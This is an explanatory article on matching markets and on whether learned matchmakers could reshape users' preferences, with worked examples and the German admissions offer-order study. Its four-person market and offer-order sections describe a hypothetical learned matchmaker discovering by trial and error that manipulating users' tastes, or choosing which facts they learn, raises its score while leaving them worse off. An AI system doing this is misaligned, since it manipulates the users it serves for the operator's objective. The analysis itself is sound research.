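# Can AI matchmakers in dating, job and ride-hailing markets learn to reshape both sides' preferences?

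## Matching platforms, learning matchmakers and what counts as a changed preference

In a two-sided market, a match forms only if a member of each side accepts the other. Dating apps, job platforms and ride-hailing services all run such markets. Two people must like each other's profiles, a recruiter must write and a candidate must answer, or a driver must accept a passenger's trip request. The matchmaker is the system that decides who meets whom. A learned matchmaker makes these decisions using a statistical model. Its operator (the company or authority that runs it) fits the model to data to maximize a measured quantity, called the objective, such as the number of matches, revenue or time spent on the app.

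Accounts of matching usually treat people's preferences as facts for the system to learn. But a system that also influences those preferences could in principle do better on its objective by changing them. Telling whether any system does this requires both evidence and a definition of a changed preference, since much that looks like a change of preference is something else.

### Markets where both sides choose

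The economist Alvin Roth observes in *Matching markets* that customers may care who sells them their morning coffee, but the seller will serve whoever comes in. Prices then determine who buys. Roth's Nobel lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Market Design* (2012), contrasts this with university admission. Stanford keeps its tuition low enough that more students want to attend than it can take, rather than raising it until just enough remain willing. It then chooses among them, and students choose among the universities that admit them.

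Such a market can be organized as a clearinghouse, in which participants submit rankings of possible partners and a central body computes the matching. American hospitals and graduating medical students have used one since 1952. The alternative is a platform, which chooses who sees whom and leaves the decision to the users. *Platform Design in Curated Dating Markets* (Rios and Torrico, 2023) describes apps such as Bumble, Hinge and Coffee Meets Bagel, which show each user only a small selection of profiles. On Coffee Meets Bagel, men go first and women see only the men who have already liked them, while on Hinge either side can start. Grindr's new premium tier, Edge, goes further by using AI to judge how compatible two profiles are and to recommend dates, at $120 a month, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026).

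A clearinghouse starts work after participants have submitted their rankings, whereas a platform operates while people are still forming their preferences. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, 2021) describes the platform's purpose as helping users form those preferences when there are far too many options to inspect.

### Deferred acceptance, step by step

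Most of economists' guarantees about matching concern clearinghouses and go back to a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of that paper, call it deferred acceptance. One side proposes, and the other side holds its best offer so far without committing to it. An example adapted from Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, has three applicants and three employers with one job each, and is small enough to follow by hand.

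| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cleo | X | Y | Z |
| Employer X | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Employer Y | Cleo | Ana | Ben |
| Employer Z | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

With the applicants proposing, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Ana applies to Y, which holds her application. Ben and Cleo both apply to X, which holds Ben's and rejects Cleo.
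2. Cleo applies to Y. Y prefers her to Ana, so it holds Cleo and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to X. X prefers her to Ben, so it holds Ana and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Y, which keeps Cleo and rejects him.
5. Ben applies to Z, which has no other applicant. No rejected applicant remains, and each employer hires the person it is holding.

Ana goes to X, Ben to Z and Cleo to Y. The procedure must always stop, because nobody applies to the same employer twice.

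This matching is stable, meaning that nobody prefers being alone and no two people prefer each other to their assigned partners. Ben would rather work for X than for Z, but he already applied to X, which rejected him for someone it preferred. The same reasoning covers every applicant in every such market, which is how Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists. A stable matching does not necessarily make everyone as happy as possible. Sending Ana to Y, Cleo to X and Ben to Z would give Ana and Cleo their first choices and leave Ben where he was. But X prefers Ben to Cleo and Ben prefers X to Z, so those two would leave their assigned partners and match with each other.

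A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes, but not for the side that receives proposals. Applicants could gain by misreporting if employers accepted them immediately instead of holding applications, as schools in Boston did under an earlier system that Roth describes. Suppose Ana applies to Y and gets the job, while X hires Ben and rejects Cleo. Cleo then applies to Y, but the job is gone and she ends up at Z, even though Y ranks her above everyone else. Y would have hired Cleo if she had claimed it was her first choice. Under deferred acceptance, she loses nothing by naming X first.

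Both guarantees take the rankings as given. If X came to prefer Cleo to Ben, the previously unstable arrangement would be stable, and deferred acceptance would produce it. Strategy-proofness means that Cleo cannot regret reporting her ranking honestly, but it does not protect her from someone who influences that ranking before she reports it.

### The learning loop

A learned matchmaker on a platform receives no complete rankings, so it has to estimate them. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, describe the system at Wantedly Visit, a job platform on which recruiters see recommended candidates and may write to them. For each pair the model estimates the chance that the recruiter writes and the chance that the candidate then replies, and multiplies the two:

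*p*(match) = *p*(recruiter writes) × *p*(candidate replies)

A job-matching platform can score each candidate by multiplying the chance that the recruiter likes the candidate by the chance that the candidate likes the job. A candidate with chances of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.10 and ranks below one with 0.3 and 0.6, who scores 0.18, even though the recruiter likes the first one more. Ranking by this product is conventional in the field, and *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) uses it as a baseline for experiments on data from a Japanese dating platform.

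The product leaves out crowding. If every list puts the same few popular employers on top, those employers get more applications than they can read. Su and colleagues therefore choose all the lists together to maximize the expected number of matches in the whole market. In their model, candidates are less likely to look at entries further down their lists (the entry in position *k* might get a look with probability 1/*k*), and employers are less likely to look at applications further down theirs. Each person's chance of a match therefore depends on what everyone else sees. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, separates the direct effect of a user's own list from the indirect effect of other people's lists, and notes that the indirect effect is almost invisible to the user.

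The system estimates each side's chance of accepting, chooses the recommendations that maximize the objective, and records who wrote, who answered and who ignored whom. The operator then refits the model to the enlarged record, and the loop repeats.

The operator chooses the objective and can change it without changing the model. Wantedly's older system maximized total matches. Ute and colleagues then boosted candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, because such users were more likely to leave the platform. They tested the change in late 2025 with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds of leaving were about 4% lower in the boosted group, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

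These formulas treat the chances of acceptance as fixed quantities, which the system estimates more or less well. In the loop, those chances can change, because this month's recommendations shape the experience behind next month's choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change*, a 2022 call for research, stresses that behaviour and preference cause each other, so a recommender that learns from behaviour can set off a runaway feedback loop. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that this makes improved predictions hard to interpret. A system that keeps relearning may predict its users better because it has learned about them, because they have changed for reasons of their own, or because it has led them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

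### Four things a matchmaker can alter

Ashton and Franklin also complain that the word "preferences" is "unconscionably vague", covering beliefs and moods as well as an ordering of alternatives. For matching markets, it helps to distinguish four things. Suppose Ben ignores employer Z in January and applies to it in March.

Ben may have seen different options. The platform listed X and Y above Z in January but no longer lists them in March, and he would still take either one over Z. Or his beliefs may have changed. He always wanted a steady job, and he now thinks Z offers one because he read a new line on its page about staff staying for years. Or his willingness to accept a job may have risen temporarily. After three rejections in a week he is ready to take almost anything, but by May he would ignore Z again. Or his lasting tastes may have changed. He has come to like the kind of work Z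 does, and would choose Z over X if both jobs were on offer and he knew all the facts.

Steering changes what people choose, through options, information or pay, without changing their preferences, whereas reshaping changes the preferences themselves. Changing someone's options or beliefs is clearly steering, and changing a lasting taste is clearly reshaping. Passing willingness is harder to classify. Ben ranks Z above having no job for a while, so his preferences have changed in some way, but they later change back. It is safest to treat passing willingness as a separate category and to ask how long it lasts.

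A log of choices shows only that Ben applied. If the log also records the other options on the screen, a choice model can take them into account to help tell whether he applied because he liked the option or because it was the best on offer. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause, 2025) found that existing choice models infer preferences well only when users choose in the way the model assumes. It proposed a model that learns from the data how users choose.

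Beliefs and tastes are harder to separate, and more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose Ben applies to Z only if the chance that its team is friendly, multiplied by what a friendly team is worth to him, exceeds 4. In January he puts the chance at 0.4 and the worth at 8, which gives 3.2, so he does not apply. In March the figure has risen to 4.8, so he applies. The rise could reflect a new belief (0.6 × 8) or a new taste (0.4 × 12), and the application looks the same either way. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) sets out the general result, standard in decision theory, that one can replace a person's belief with any other probability strictly between 0 and 1, rescale the utilities to compensate, and predict exactly the same choices. The usual solution, as Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy*, is to assume that what an outcome is worth to a person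 does not depend on which state of the world is true. His own solution needs extra data on the person's beliefs about a related matter in which they have no stake.

Asking people directly is the obvious way to get more data, but their answers can be unreliable. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that showing users a predicted rating moves their own rating towards it. A compatibility score on a dating profile could have the same effect, and a higher rating given beside such a score would not be enough to tell whether the user's beliefs, mood or tastes had changed.

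### Discovering a taste and acquiring one

Even a lasting change in someone's choices may not be reshaping, because people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. By 1940 American hospitals were hiring medical students two years before graduation. Roth imagines a student who takes a top surgery job on the strength of an A in anatomy and learns a year later that he faints at the sight of blood. His ranking of jobs would reverse even though nobody had manipulated it.

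*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but does not know them. Each experience gives her some enjoyment plus random noise, and she estimates her tastes from her whole history by ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. Her estimated preferences can therefore change even though her true ones do not. A provider chooses which things she experiences together, which determines what she can learn. If every remote job she has held was also at a start-up, she cannot tell which of the two she enjoyed. In the model, she learns fastest by experiencing goods one at a time, and bundles weighted towards what she already consumes most slow her learning. A provider who knows her mistakes can choose bundles that, on average, she enjoys as much as she expects to, so that she keeps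 buying without correcting those mistakes.

In this model, people's evaluations shift and are inconsistent even though their tastes never change. Psychologists often take such evaluations as a sign that people construct their preferences on the spot. A job seeker who warms to start-ups after a platform has shown her many of them may therefore have discovered a taste or acquired one, and her applications are consistent with either. The model is about consumers and goods, and discovery is harder to tell from acquisition in a matching market, because she can only try the employers who accept her. Even when people are only discovering fixed tastes, a provider that controls the order of their experiences can keep their estimates of those tastes wrong for a long time.

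Calling a change reshaping requires a baseline, meaning the preferences the person had, or would have had, without the matchmaker's influence. That baseline is hard to establish for somebody who meets all her dates through one app. Some departures from it are also welcome. Of Ashton and Franklin, one dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. They argue that only a person's preferences about his own preferences can separate the shifts he welcomes from manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence the preferences it serves, and concludes that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

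### Four questions for each case

With the baseline this uncertain, a verdict on any particular matchmaker has to come in parts.

1. Did the objective reward the change? Much depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the matchmaker counts the consequences of a choice. A system that maximizes this week's matches gains nothing from a taste that matures next year. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy.

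2. Did preferences change, or only choices? Good evidence would be a different ranking of the same options, with the same information, some time after the influence has stopped. Clicks and acceptances alone are weak evidence.

3. Did it happen on one side or both? Because a match needs two acceptances, the gain from persuading one person depends on the other. Raising Ben's chance of applying by 0.1 adds 0.09 expected matches if the employer would take him with probability 0.9, and only 0.01 if that probability is 0.1. A matchmaker that counts matches therefore gains most by warming people to partners who would already have them, and for that it need only move one side.

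4. Did a learner find it, or did people design it? Staff who write a persuasive feature know that it exists and can remove it. A learner that arrives at the same influence by maximizing its objective may do so without anyone at the company having intended it, and may arrive there again after the next refit.

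## A four-person market where changing minds pays the matchmaker

A four-person market is enough to show how a matchmaker can gain from changing what its users want, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly and the resulting match is stable. The classic guarantees of matching theory hold in this market, but they don't rule out changes to the preferences themselves.

### Why proposers can afford to be honest

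*Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (Dubins and Freedman, 1981) and *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) independently proved that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes. Dubins and Freedman imagine equal numbers of students and universities, with one place at each university. One student, whom they call Machiavelli, considers applying to universities in an order that misstates his preferences. The order of students' turns does not affect the final matching, so he can wait until all the others have places. At that point one university still has no applicant, and the procedure ends as soon as someone applies there.

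When Machiavelli applies somewhere, he may displace another student, who then applies to her next choice and may displace a third. Dubins and Freedman show that if he makes extra applications, every application and rejection that would have happened without them still happens at some point. The order in which he applies makes no difference.

Now suppose that honesty gets him his fourth choice, after his first three reject him, and that some lie would get him his second. If the lie involves no university he likes less than his second choice, then when he is honest he makes all the same applications, and more, before his third choice rejects him. Everything the lie would set off, including the application to the empty university, must therefore have happened by then. But that application ends the procedure, and the honest procedure was still going when his third choice rejected him. So his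 second choice must reject him if he tells a lie of this kind. Adding universities he likes less to the lie would not help, because his second choice would still reject him.

Students who lie together cannot all do better either, but one of them can gain while another loses nothing, as David Gale showed with an example of three students.

### Why no stable mechanism protects both sides

The receiving side has no such guarantee. Suppose a market has two workers, A1 and A2, and two clients, B1 and B2, who each want to hire one worker.

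| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | B2 |
| A2 | B2 | B1 |
| B1 | A2 | A1 |
| B2 | A1 | A2 |

This market has two stable matchings. Either both workers get their first choice (A1 with B1, A2 with B2), or both clients do (A1 with B2, A2 with B1). If the workers propose, the procedure stops after one round and both workers get their first choice.

B1 can do better by rejecting A1, as if she would rather hire nobody. A1 then applies to B2, who prefers him to A2 and lets A2 go. A2 then applies to B1, who hires A2, her first choice.

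The trick does not depend on deferred acceptance, because once B1 declares A1 unacceptable, the clients' favourite is the only stable matching left and any stable mechanism must produce it. If a mechanism instead chose the clients' favourite when everyone reports truthfully, A1 could gain by declaring B2 unacceptable. Either way, someone has a reason to lie, so no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides. Roth's original proof used three people on each side, and the smaller version appears in his 2007 survey.

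This weakness has limits. Roth also proved that the receiving side never gains by lying about a first choice, and B1 gained without doing so. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, cite work showing that deferred acceptance is approximately strategy-proof for everyone. They also cite experiments, surveys and field data in which many applicants misreport their preferences even though honesty is their best strategy.

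B1's lie works because a clearinghouse matches people using only the lists they submit. If somebody had persuaded her that A1 was impossible to work with, she would have truthfully submitted the same list and got the same worker.

### Two matches instead of one

In the next market, each person would rather stay unmatched than accept their second choice. Both workers would take a job only from B1, and both clients would hire only A2.

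| | Accepts at baseline | Accepts after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | B1, then B2 |
| A2 | B1 | B1 |
| B1 | A2 | A2 |
| B2 | A2 | A2, then A1 |

At baseline, A1 and A2 both apply to B1, who holds A2 and rejects A1. A1 has nowhere else to apply, so the procedure ends with one match.

Suppose A1 comes to accept B2, though he still prefers B1, and B2 comes to accept A1, though she still prefers A2. B1 still rejects A1, who now applies to B2. She has no other applicant, so she hires him, and the market has two matches.

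A matchmaker that counts matches has doubled its score, which it could not have done by picking a different stable matching. In *Matching Theory*, a set of lecture slides, Manea (2016) proves that the same people go unmatched in every stable matching. When workers propose, deferred acceptance produces the stable matching that is best for every worker and worst for every client. Any worker who is matched in some stable matching is therefore matched in this one, and any client who is matched in this one is matched in all the others. Switching to another stable matching can therefore only reduce the number of matched workers and only increase the number of matched clients. Since every match contains one of each, neither number can change. Manea notes that, as a result, no stable mechanism can send more young doctors to rural hospitals that struggle to attract them.

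At baseline, A2 and B1 are the only two people in the four-person market who accept each other, so even if the matchmaker gives up stability, it can add a match only if preferences change.

They must also change on both sides, because A1 and B2, the two without partners, each want someone who is taken. If only A1 changes, he applies to B2 and she turns him down, and if only B2 changes, he never applies. It would not help if B1 came to accept A1 as a second choice, or if A2 came to accept B2, because A2 and B1 would still choose each other. In a larger market, someone free might already be willing to accept A1, and then changing A1 would be enough.

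Before and after the change, the outcome is the only stable matching for the preferences people hold at the time. Nobody can gain by lying in either case, because A2 and B1 have their first choices and nothing A1 or B2 could report would make those two want anyone else.

But at baseline, A1 preferred no work to working for B2, and B2 preferred hiring nobody to hiring A1. The match makes both worse off by those preferences and better off by their new ones.

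### Why the horizon matters

Suppose that the market runs again every day, as it does in gig work, and that the matchmaker can change people's preferences only by showing them to each other. Showing A1 and B2 to each other takes up space that would have gone to A2 and B1, who then miss each other one time in ten, so the market loses 0.1 of a match on average that day. From the next day on, A1 and B2 each accept the other with probability 0.4, independently. Both accept with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so each later day brings 0.16 of an extra match on average.

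| Days the matchmaker counts | Expected matches without showing | Expected matches with showing on day 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.22 | +0.22 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 11.34 | +1.34 |

A matchmaker that maximizes matches over two days will show A1 and B2 to each other, but one that maximizes only today's matches will not. The two-day matchmaker will still show them to each other if it values tomorrow's matches less than today's, as long as a match tomorrow is worth more than 0.625 of a match today (0.1 ÷ 0.16).

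A temporary change of taste would produce the same two-day gain, because A1 and B2 need only be willing on the second day. A lasting change is more valuable only if the matchmaker is optimizing over a longer period.

A learned matchmaker could find this policy without any model of preferences, by showing A1 and B2 to each other in some markets and comparing the two-day totals with those from other markets. The gain is small compared with the effect of luck, but over about 250 markets like this one, the average gain would reach twice its standard error. The matchmaker would learn nothing by experimenting on one side at a time, because 0.4 × 0 is 0. It has to influence both people at once, as a platform does when it recommends two people to each other.

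The 0.4 is invented, but research on a real platform supports the idea that today's recommendations affect later matches. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studies Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts. Workers save job templates as favourites and get a notification whenever a firm posts a shift from one of them. A recommender that maximized the chance of a save kept showing popular templates that produced few shifts. In simulations, 57.6% of workers looking for a shift found one in each round with this recommender, compared with 70.0% with a design that favoured templates with unfilled shifts.

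Sekiya and colleagues then made the new design the default in one prefecture, Aomori, for a month and compared it with neighbouring Iwate. Matches rose, but the average number of workers who had saved each template did not detectably change. They point out that favourites build up gradually, so a month may be too short to see the full effect. A short trial could miss a slow change in tastes for the same reason.

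On Timee, though, workers build up a list of saved options, and filling that list is steering. The results also give some reason to doubt that repetition persuades people. Workers were more likely to save a template they saw under the new design, and Sekiya and colleagues attribute this mainly to greater variety, with fewer repeats of the same template.

Operators have good reasons to lengthen the matchmaker's horizon. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) simulated a platform with viewers and content providers. A policy that maximized immediate results concentrated exposure on a few providers. Other providers left, and in the long run viewers were worse off too. A policy that accounted for the effect on participation did better. But lengthening the horizon to keep people from leaving also makes it worthwhile for the matchmaker to give up some immediate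 results in order to change what people accept.

### Breaking a match takes only one person

The operator's objective reverses if a match ends both people's search and the operator earns money for each user who is still active. In the market with two matches, the operator then gains if A1 alone changes and stops accepting B2. A1 no longer applies to B2, and B1 still rejects him, so both he and B2 keep looking on the platform.

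Both people must accept for a match to form, so a single refusal prevents it. If the matchmaker can change each person's mind with probability 0.4, it creates a match between two unwilling people with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it tries to put two willing people off each other, it prevents the match with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, four times as high. If it can reach only one of them, it still prevents the match with probability 0.4.

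Participants already use this asymmetry. *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak, 2025) mentions schools that raise fees or require uniforms to deter students they do not want. This steers those students away from applying, so the school never has to reject anyone, but it does not reshape the students' preferences.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2020), in *Bribery and Control in Stable Marriage*, studied what an outsider can achieve by altering a matching market, for instance by reordering people's preference lists or making a pair unacceptable to each other. They note that an outsider could do this by changing people's true preferences, for example by advertising a possible partner. They asked how hard it is to compute the smallest set of changes that achieves a given goal. If the goal is to make one chosen matching the only stable one,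 there is a fast method when the outsider rules out pairs, but the problem is NP-hard when the outsider reorders lists, meaning that no known method is fast on every large market.

Boehmer and colleagues describe such hardness results as protection against manipulation, but they add that the results only show that finding the smallest attack is hard in the worst case. A learned matchmaker only needs to find some influence that increases its reward, which it can do by trial and error.

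Whether the operator gains by preventing a match depends on whether matched users stay on the platform. Let *s* be the probability that a matched user is still active next month, and *q* the probability for an unmatched user. Preventing the match between A1 and B2 changes the expected number of active users by 2(*q* − *s*). If couples leave together, *s* is close to zero and the operator gains, which is the worry about dating platforms that earn more when users search longer.

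On many apps, however, a match means only that two people have liked each other's profiles. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of a large dating platform were much more likely to leave within a month if they had few such matches. The first few matches made the most difference. There *s* is larger than *q*, and an operator paid per active user would lose money by making A1 like B2 less. Ute and colleagues stress that the similar pattern on their job platform is predictive and not causal. People may get fewer messages because they are already losing interest.

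Kishimoto and colleagues designed a recommender that gives matches to the users whose chance of staying would rise most. In their model, each additional match raises that chance less than the last, and past some point more matches may not raise it at all. Giving a user matches beyond that point would not help the recommender maximize retention, even if the user wanted them.

### What strategy-proofness covers

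Strategy-proofness has a precise definition. Write *P* for everyone's true preferences and *P*ᵢ for those of person *i*. Write *P*′ᵢ for any other list that *i* could submit, and *P*₋ᵢ for the lists of everyone else. A mechanism φ that assigns each person a partner is strategy-proof for *i* if, for every *P* and every *P*′ᵢ,

φᵢ(*P*) is at least as good for *i* as φᵢ(*P*′ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ), judged by *P*ᵢ.

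The definition compares two lists that a person with given preferences might submit. It holds for A1 before he accepts B2 and again afterwards, when his true preferences have changed. It doesn't restrict what the operator does to him in between.

The inequality still limits the effects of the operator's influence. Suppose *P*′ᵢ is what A1 really wants after the operator has influenced him. He submits the same list as if he had lied about his baseline preferences, so the mechanism assigns him the same partner. Therefore, if the operator changes only one proposer's preferences, that proposer can never end up better off, judged by his baseline preferences.

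A stronger theorem, which Roth's survey credits to Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, extends this to groups drawn from both sides. If a group of men and women misreport their preferences and the mechanism produces a matching that is stable for the reported lists, they cannot all prefer it to every matching that is stable for their true preferences. The same mathematics applies if the true preferences are the baseline and the reported ones are those people hold after the operator's influence. If a market has only one stable matching at baseline, as the four-person market does, an operator that reshapes a group's preferences and keeps the result stable must leave at least one member no better off by their baseline preferences. In the four-person market, A1 and B2 both do worse. People whose preferences the operator left alone may still gain.

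An operator whose objective is the number of matches still has a reason to change people's preferences. But it cannot defend the change by appealing to what all the affected people originally wanted. It has to argue that their new preferences are a better guide.

### When the new acceptance is a discovery

That argument is sometimes right. A1 may have turned B2 down without knowing what working for her was like. If he would have accepted her had he known, his baseline list was a mistake and the recommendation corrected it. In that case, a rule that held everyone to their first list would have left A1 out of work and B2 without a worker because of opinions neither would have kept. People do seem to work out what they want during matching. For example, applicants to German universities are more likely to accept offers that arrive early.

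Like any record of choices, A1's new list looks the same whether he discovered a taste he already had or acquired a new one. The matchmaker earns 0.16 either way, so its objective doesn't favor discovering tastes over changing them.

Even if the matchmaker could only cause discoveries, it would not cause all of them. Suppose A1 is wrong about two clients. He rejects one he would enjoy working for and accepts another he would dislike if he knew more about her. A matchmaker scored on the number of matches gains by correcting the first mistake and loses by correcting the second, so it would correct only the first. Everything A1 learned would be true, but he would still accept more clients than he would if he had all the facts.

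## German university admissions, where early offers are accepted more often

The four-person market example assumed that a recommendation changed what people would accept. In German university admissions, a real case, the order in which offers arrive affects which ones people take, although matching theory ignores this order. Grenet, He and Kübler (2022), in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, found that students accepted early offers more often than later ones, even though the early offers were no more desirable.

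### Deferred acceptance in real time

Many German degree programs have more applicants than places. Students apply to several programs and rank their applications through Hochschulstart, the national clearinghouse. The clearinghouse uses deferred acceptance with the universities proposing, but it runs the first stages in real time.

1. A university ranks the applicants to a program and releases the ranking. Those at the top receive offers.
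2. A student with an offer can accept it and stop searching, or hold it and see what else arrives.
3. When a student gives up an offer, the next applicant on the ranking receives one.
4. At the end, a computer works through the remaining rounds, using the students' own rankings.

A student in the German system can hold several offers and decide later, whereas in the textbook procedure the computer keeps only her best offer so far and immediately rejects the others.

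The early offers also don't expire, so a German student gives up nothing by waiting. In some job markets, employers make "exploding" offers that lapse within days. The deadline is enough to explain why people accept those before seeing the alternatives, without a theory of preferences.

If an applicant knows her own preferences, the order in which offers arrive should make no difference, because she will choose the best of the offers she ends up with. Strategy-proofness theorems also assume that each participant knows her ranking, so they don't rule out an effect of offer order.

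### Why the timing is close to random

An offer's timing depends heavily on when the university finishes processing its applications. The comparison is therefore a quasi-experiment, meaning that circumstances varied the timing almost at random. This makes it less likely that early and late offers differ in other ways. If the best programs had the quickest admissions offices, for example, students would accept early offers more often simply because they came from better programs.

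Offers arrive at different times because universities release their rankings on different dates. Hochschule München, a university of applied sciences, plans to release its 2026 rankings by 14 August. The University of Hamburg's *Step 3*, a guide for applicants, gives the last week of July. Someone near the top of both rankings would hold Hamburg's offer for about two weeks before hearing from Munich, and the dates are unrelated to which city she prefers. Grenet and colleagues also tested whether early offers were accepted more often because they were more desirable, and found that they were not more desirable.

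The study covers the winter of 2015/16, when 89 universities and 465 programs took part. By 2023/24, the system had grown to 157 universities and 1,915 programs, according to *Dialogue-oriented service procedure*, a guide to German admissions.

The finding has held up under independent checks. Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced the main results in one statistical program, then rebuilt the dataset from scratch and reproduced them in another, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the effect. Rosmer also used new data to test the assumption that the timing of offers was as good as random, recalculated the standard errors in different ways and tried another statistical model. These checks address whether early offers raised acceptance, but they can't establish why.

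### Looking first at the offer in hand

Grenet and colleagues argue that students discover their preferences gradually and with effort. To find out whether a program suits them, students visit, read about it and talk to people who study there. That effort is wasted if the program then rejects them, so it makes sense to start with one that has already offered them a place.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could favor early offers. Mira has applied to programs A, B and C. Each is worth 10 to her if it suits her and 2 if it doesn't. She thinks the two equally likely, so each program is worth 6 on average. She could find out whether a program suits her by visiting it, but she has only one free weekend. By that weekend, A has made her an offer, and she thinks B and C each have a 50% chance of making one.

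If she visits A, half the time it suits her and she gets 10. If it doesn't suit her, she takes B or C if either makes an offer (probability ¾) and otherwise settles for A, averaging 5 across these two outcomes. Visiting A therefore gives her an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. Visiting B helps only if B suits her and makes an offer (probability ¼), so it gives her an average of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7, and she visits A instead.

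Suppose B and C both make offers after all. Mira accepts A if the visit went well, which has probability ½. Otherwise she picks B or C, which look the same to her, so each has probability ¼. If B had made the first offer, she would have visited B instead, and B would have had probability ½. The first program to make an offer is twice as likely to get her as either of the others, even though all three are equally good and her tastes never change.

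An early offer does not always help a program. With only two programs, she would accept the one she visited half the time, so making the first offer would gain it nothing. In the example with three, A benefits because a good visit lifts it above both B and C, while B and C split the cases in which the visit goes badly. An early offer can even hurt a program that usually disappoints visitors.

In this account, the order of offers steers students by affecting which facts they learn. Mira's estimate of A changes, but what she would enjoy stays the same, so she discovers a taste rather than acquiring one. Unlike in the four-person market, there is some evidence for that reading here. Grenet and colleagues also surveyed students, and the answers fit the idea that they were still working out their preferences.

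### Other reasons to favor an early offer

Students may grow attached to an offer they hold. People often value a thing more once it is theirs, and someone who has spent two weeks imagining life in Hamburg may come to want Hamburg more. Of the possible explanations, this one comes closest to reshaping preferences, because her ranking would change without her learning anything about the program.

The early offer might also be worth more to a student for practical reasons, because it gives her longer to find a flat and accepting it ends a stressful summer. Or she might take it as a sign that the university is especially keen on her, when its office was just quick. Either the option's value to her or her beliefs about the university would then have changed, but her tastes could be the same as before.

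These explanations are hard to separate. If students are discovering their preferences, early offers should matter less to those who already know the programs well, such as students who grew up nearby. Familiarity with a program should make less difference if students are simply attached to the offer they already hold. But students who grew up nearby are also less likely to need a flat, so a weaker effect among them would fit the housing explanation as well as the discovery one.

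Asking students again later wouldn't help much either. By then they would have spent months at one university, so a new ranking would reflect their experience there as well as any lasting effect of the offer. Grenet and colleagues say that their results are "consistent with" costly discovery, and acceptances and survey answers can't support a much stronger claim. The order effect is well supported, but it is less certain, though plausible, that it involved no change in taste.

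### What an operator could do with the order

The order of offers on Hochschulstart came from the schedules of dozens of admissions offices. Nobody arranged it to influence students, and no algorithm was optimizing it. The study also measures only how students respond to offers, not whether universities come to want different students. It therefore shows that learned matchmakers could use the order of offers to influence students' choices. A private platform that controlled when offers went out could do this for its own ends.

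Sending a favored program's offer first isn't always the best policy. Suppose program D replaces C in Mira's example, and all three programs again make her an offer in the end. D suits only one student in five. It is worth 18 to her if it suits her and 3 if it doesn't, so it too is worth 6 on average.

| First offer to arrive | Program Mira visits | Chance she accepts D | Average value to Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
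| A | A | 25% | 8.0 |
| D | D | 20% | 8.4 |

When D's offer comes first, Mira visits D and usually finds that it doesn't suit her. When A's comes first, she spends her weekend visiting A, and if A disappoints her, she may accept D without having seen it. An operator that earns a fee for each place D fills will therefore hold D's offer back. D then fills more places, but Mira does worse on average because she loses the chance to find out whether she is one of the few who would love D. Although every offer is real and everything she learns is true, the operator gains by choosing which facts she learns, as did the matchmaker that corrected only A1's useful mistakes.

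A learned matchmaker could find the more profitable order by trial and error, as in the four-person market, without knowing any of this about D. Given the figures in the table, it would need to try each order on about 560 students for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Unlike in that market, it wouldn't need a long horizon, because the gain from changing the order of offers comes as soon as students reply.

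Some universities that time their own offers already compete in this way. In Britain, less selective universities have used early unconditional offers to draw strong applicants away from more selective ones, although graduation rates rose. These offers appeal to applicants both because they come early and because they remove the risk of missing the required grades.

### Releasing early offers together

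Grenet and colleagues propose a mechanism that collects the early offers and releases them in a batch. Students learn which programs are available to them before they start looking closely, and no program gains by making its offer first. If A, B and D all wrote to Mira on the same day, she would choose to visit D, where a visit is worth most to her, and do as well as in the second row of the table.

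Batching also has an advantage over the ordinary clearinghouse, in which students submit their rankings before they have any offers. Suppose programs A, B and C from the earlier example each make Mira an offer with probability one half, and having no place is worth 0. If she never visits a program, she averages 5.25. If she visits one before any offers arrive and ranks it first or last depending on what she learns, she averages 6.0, because the visit is sometimes wasted on a program that rejects her. If she sees her offers first, she averages 6.25 with half as many visits, because she needs to visit only when she has at least two offers, which happens half the time.

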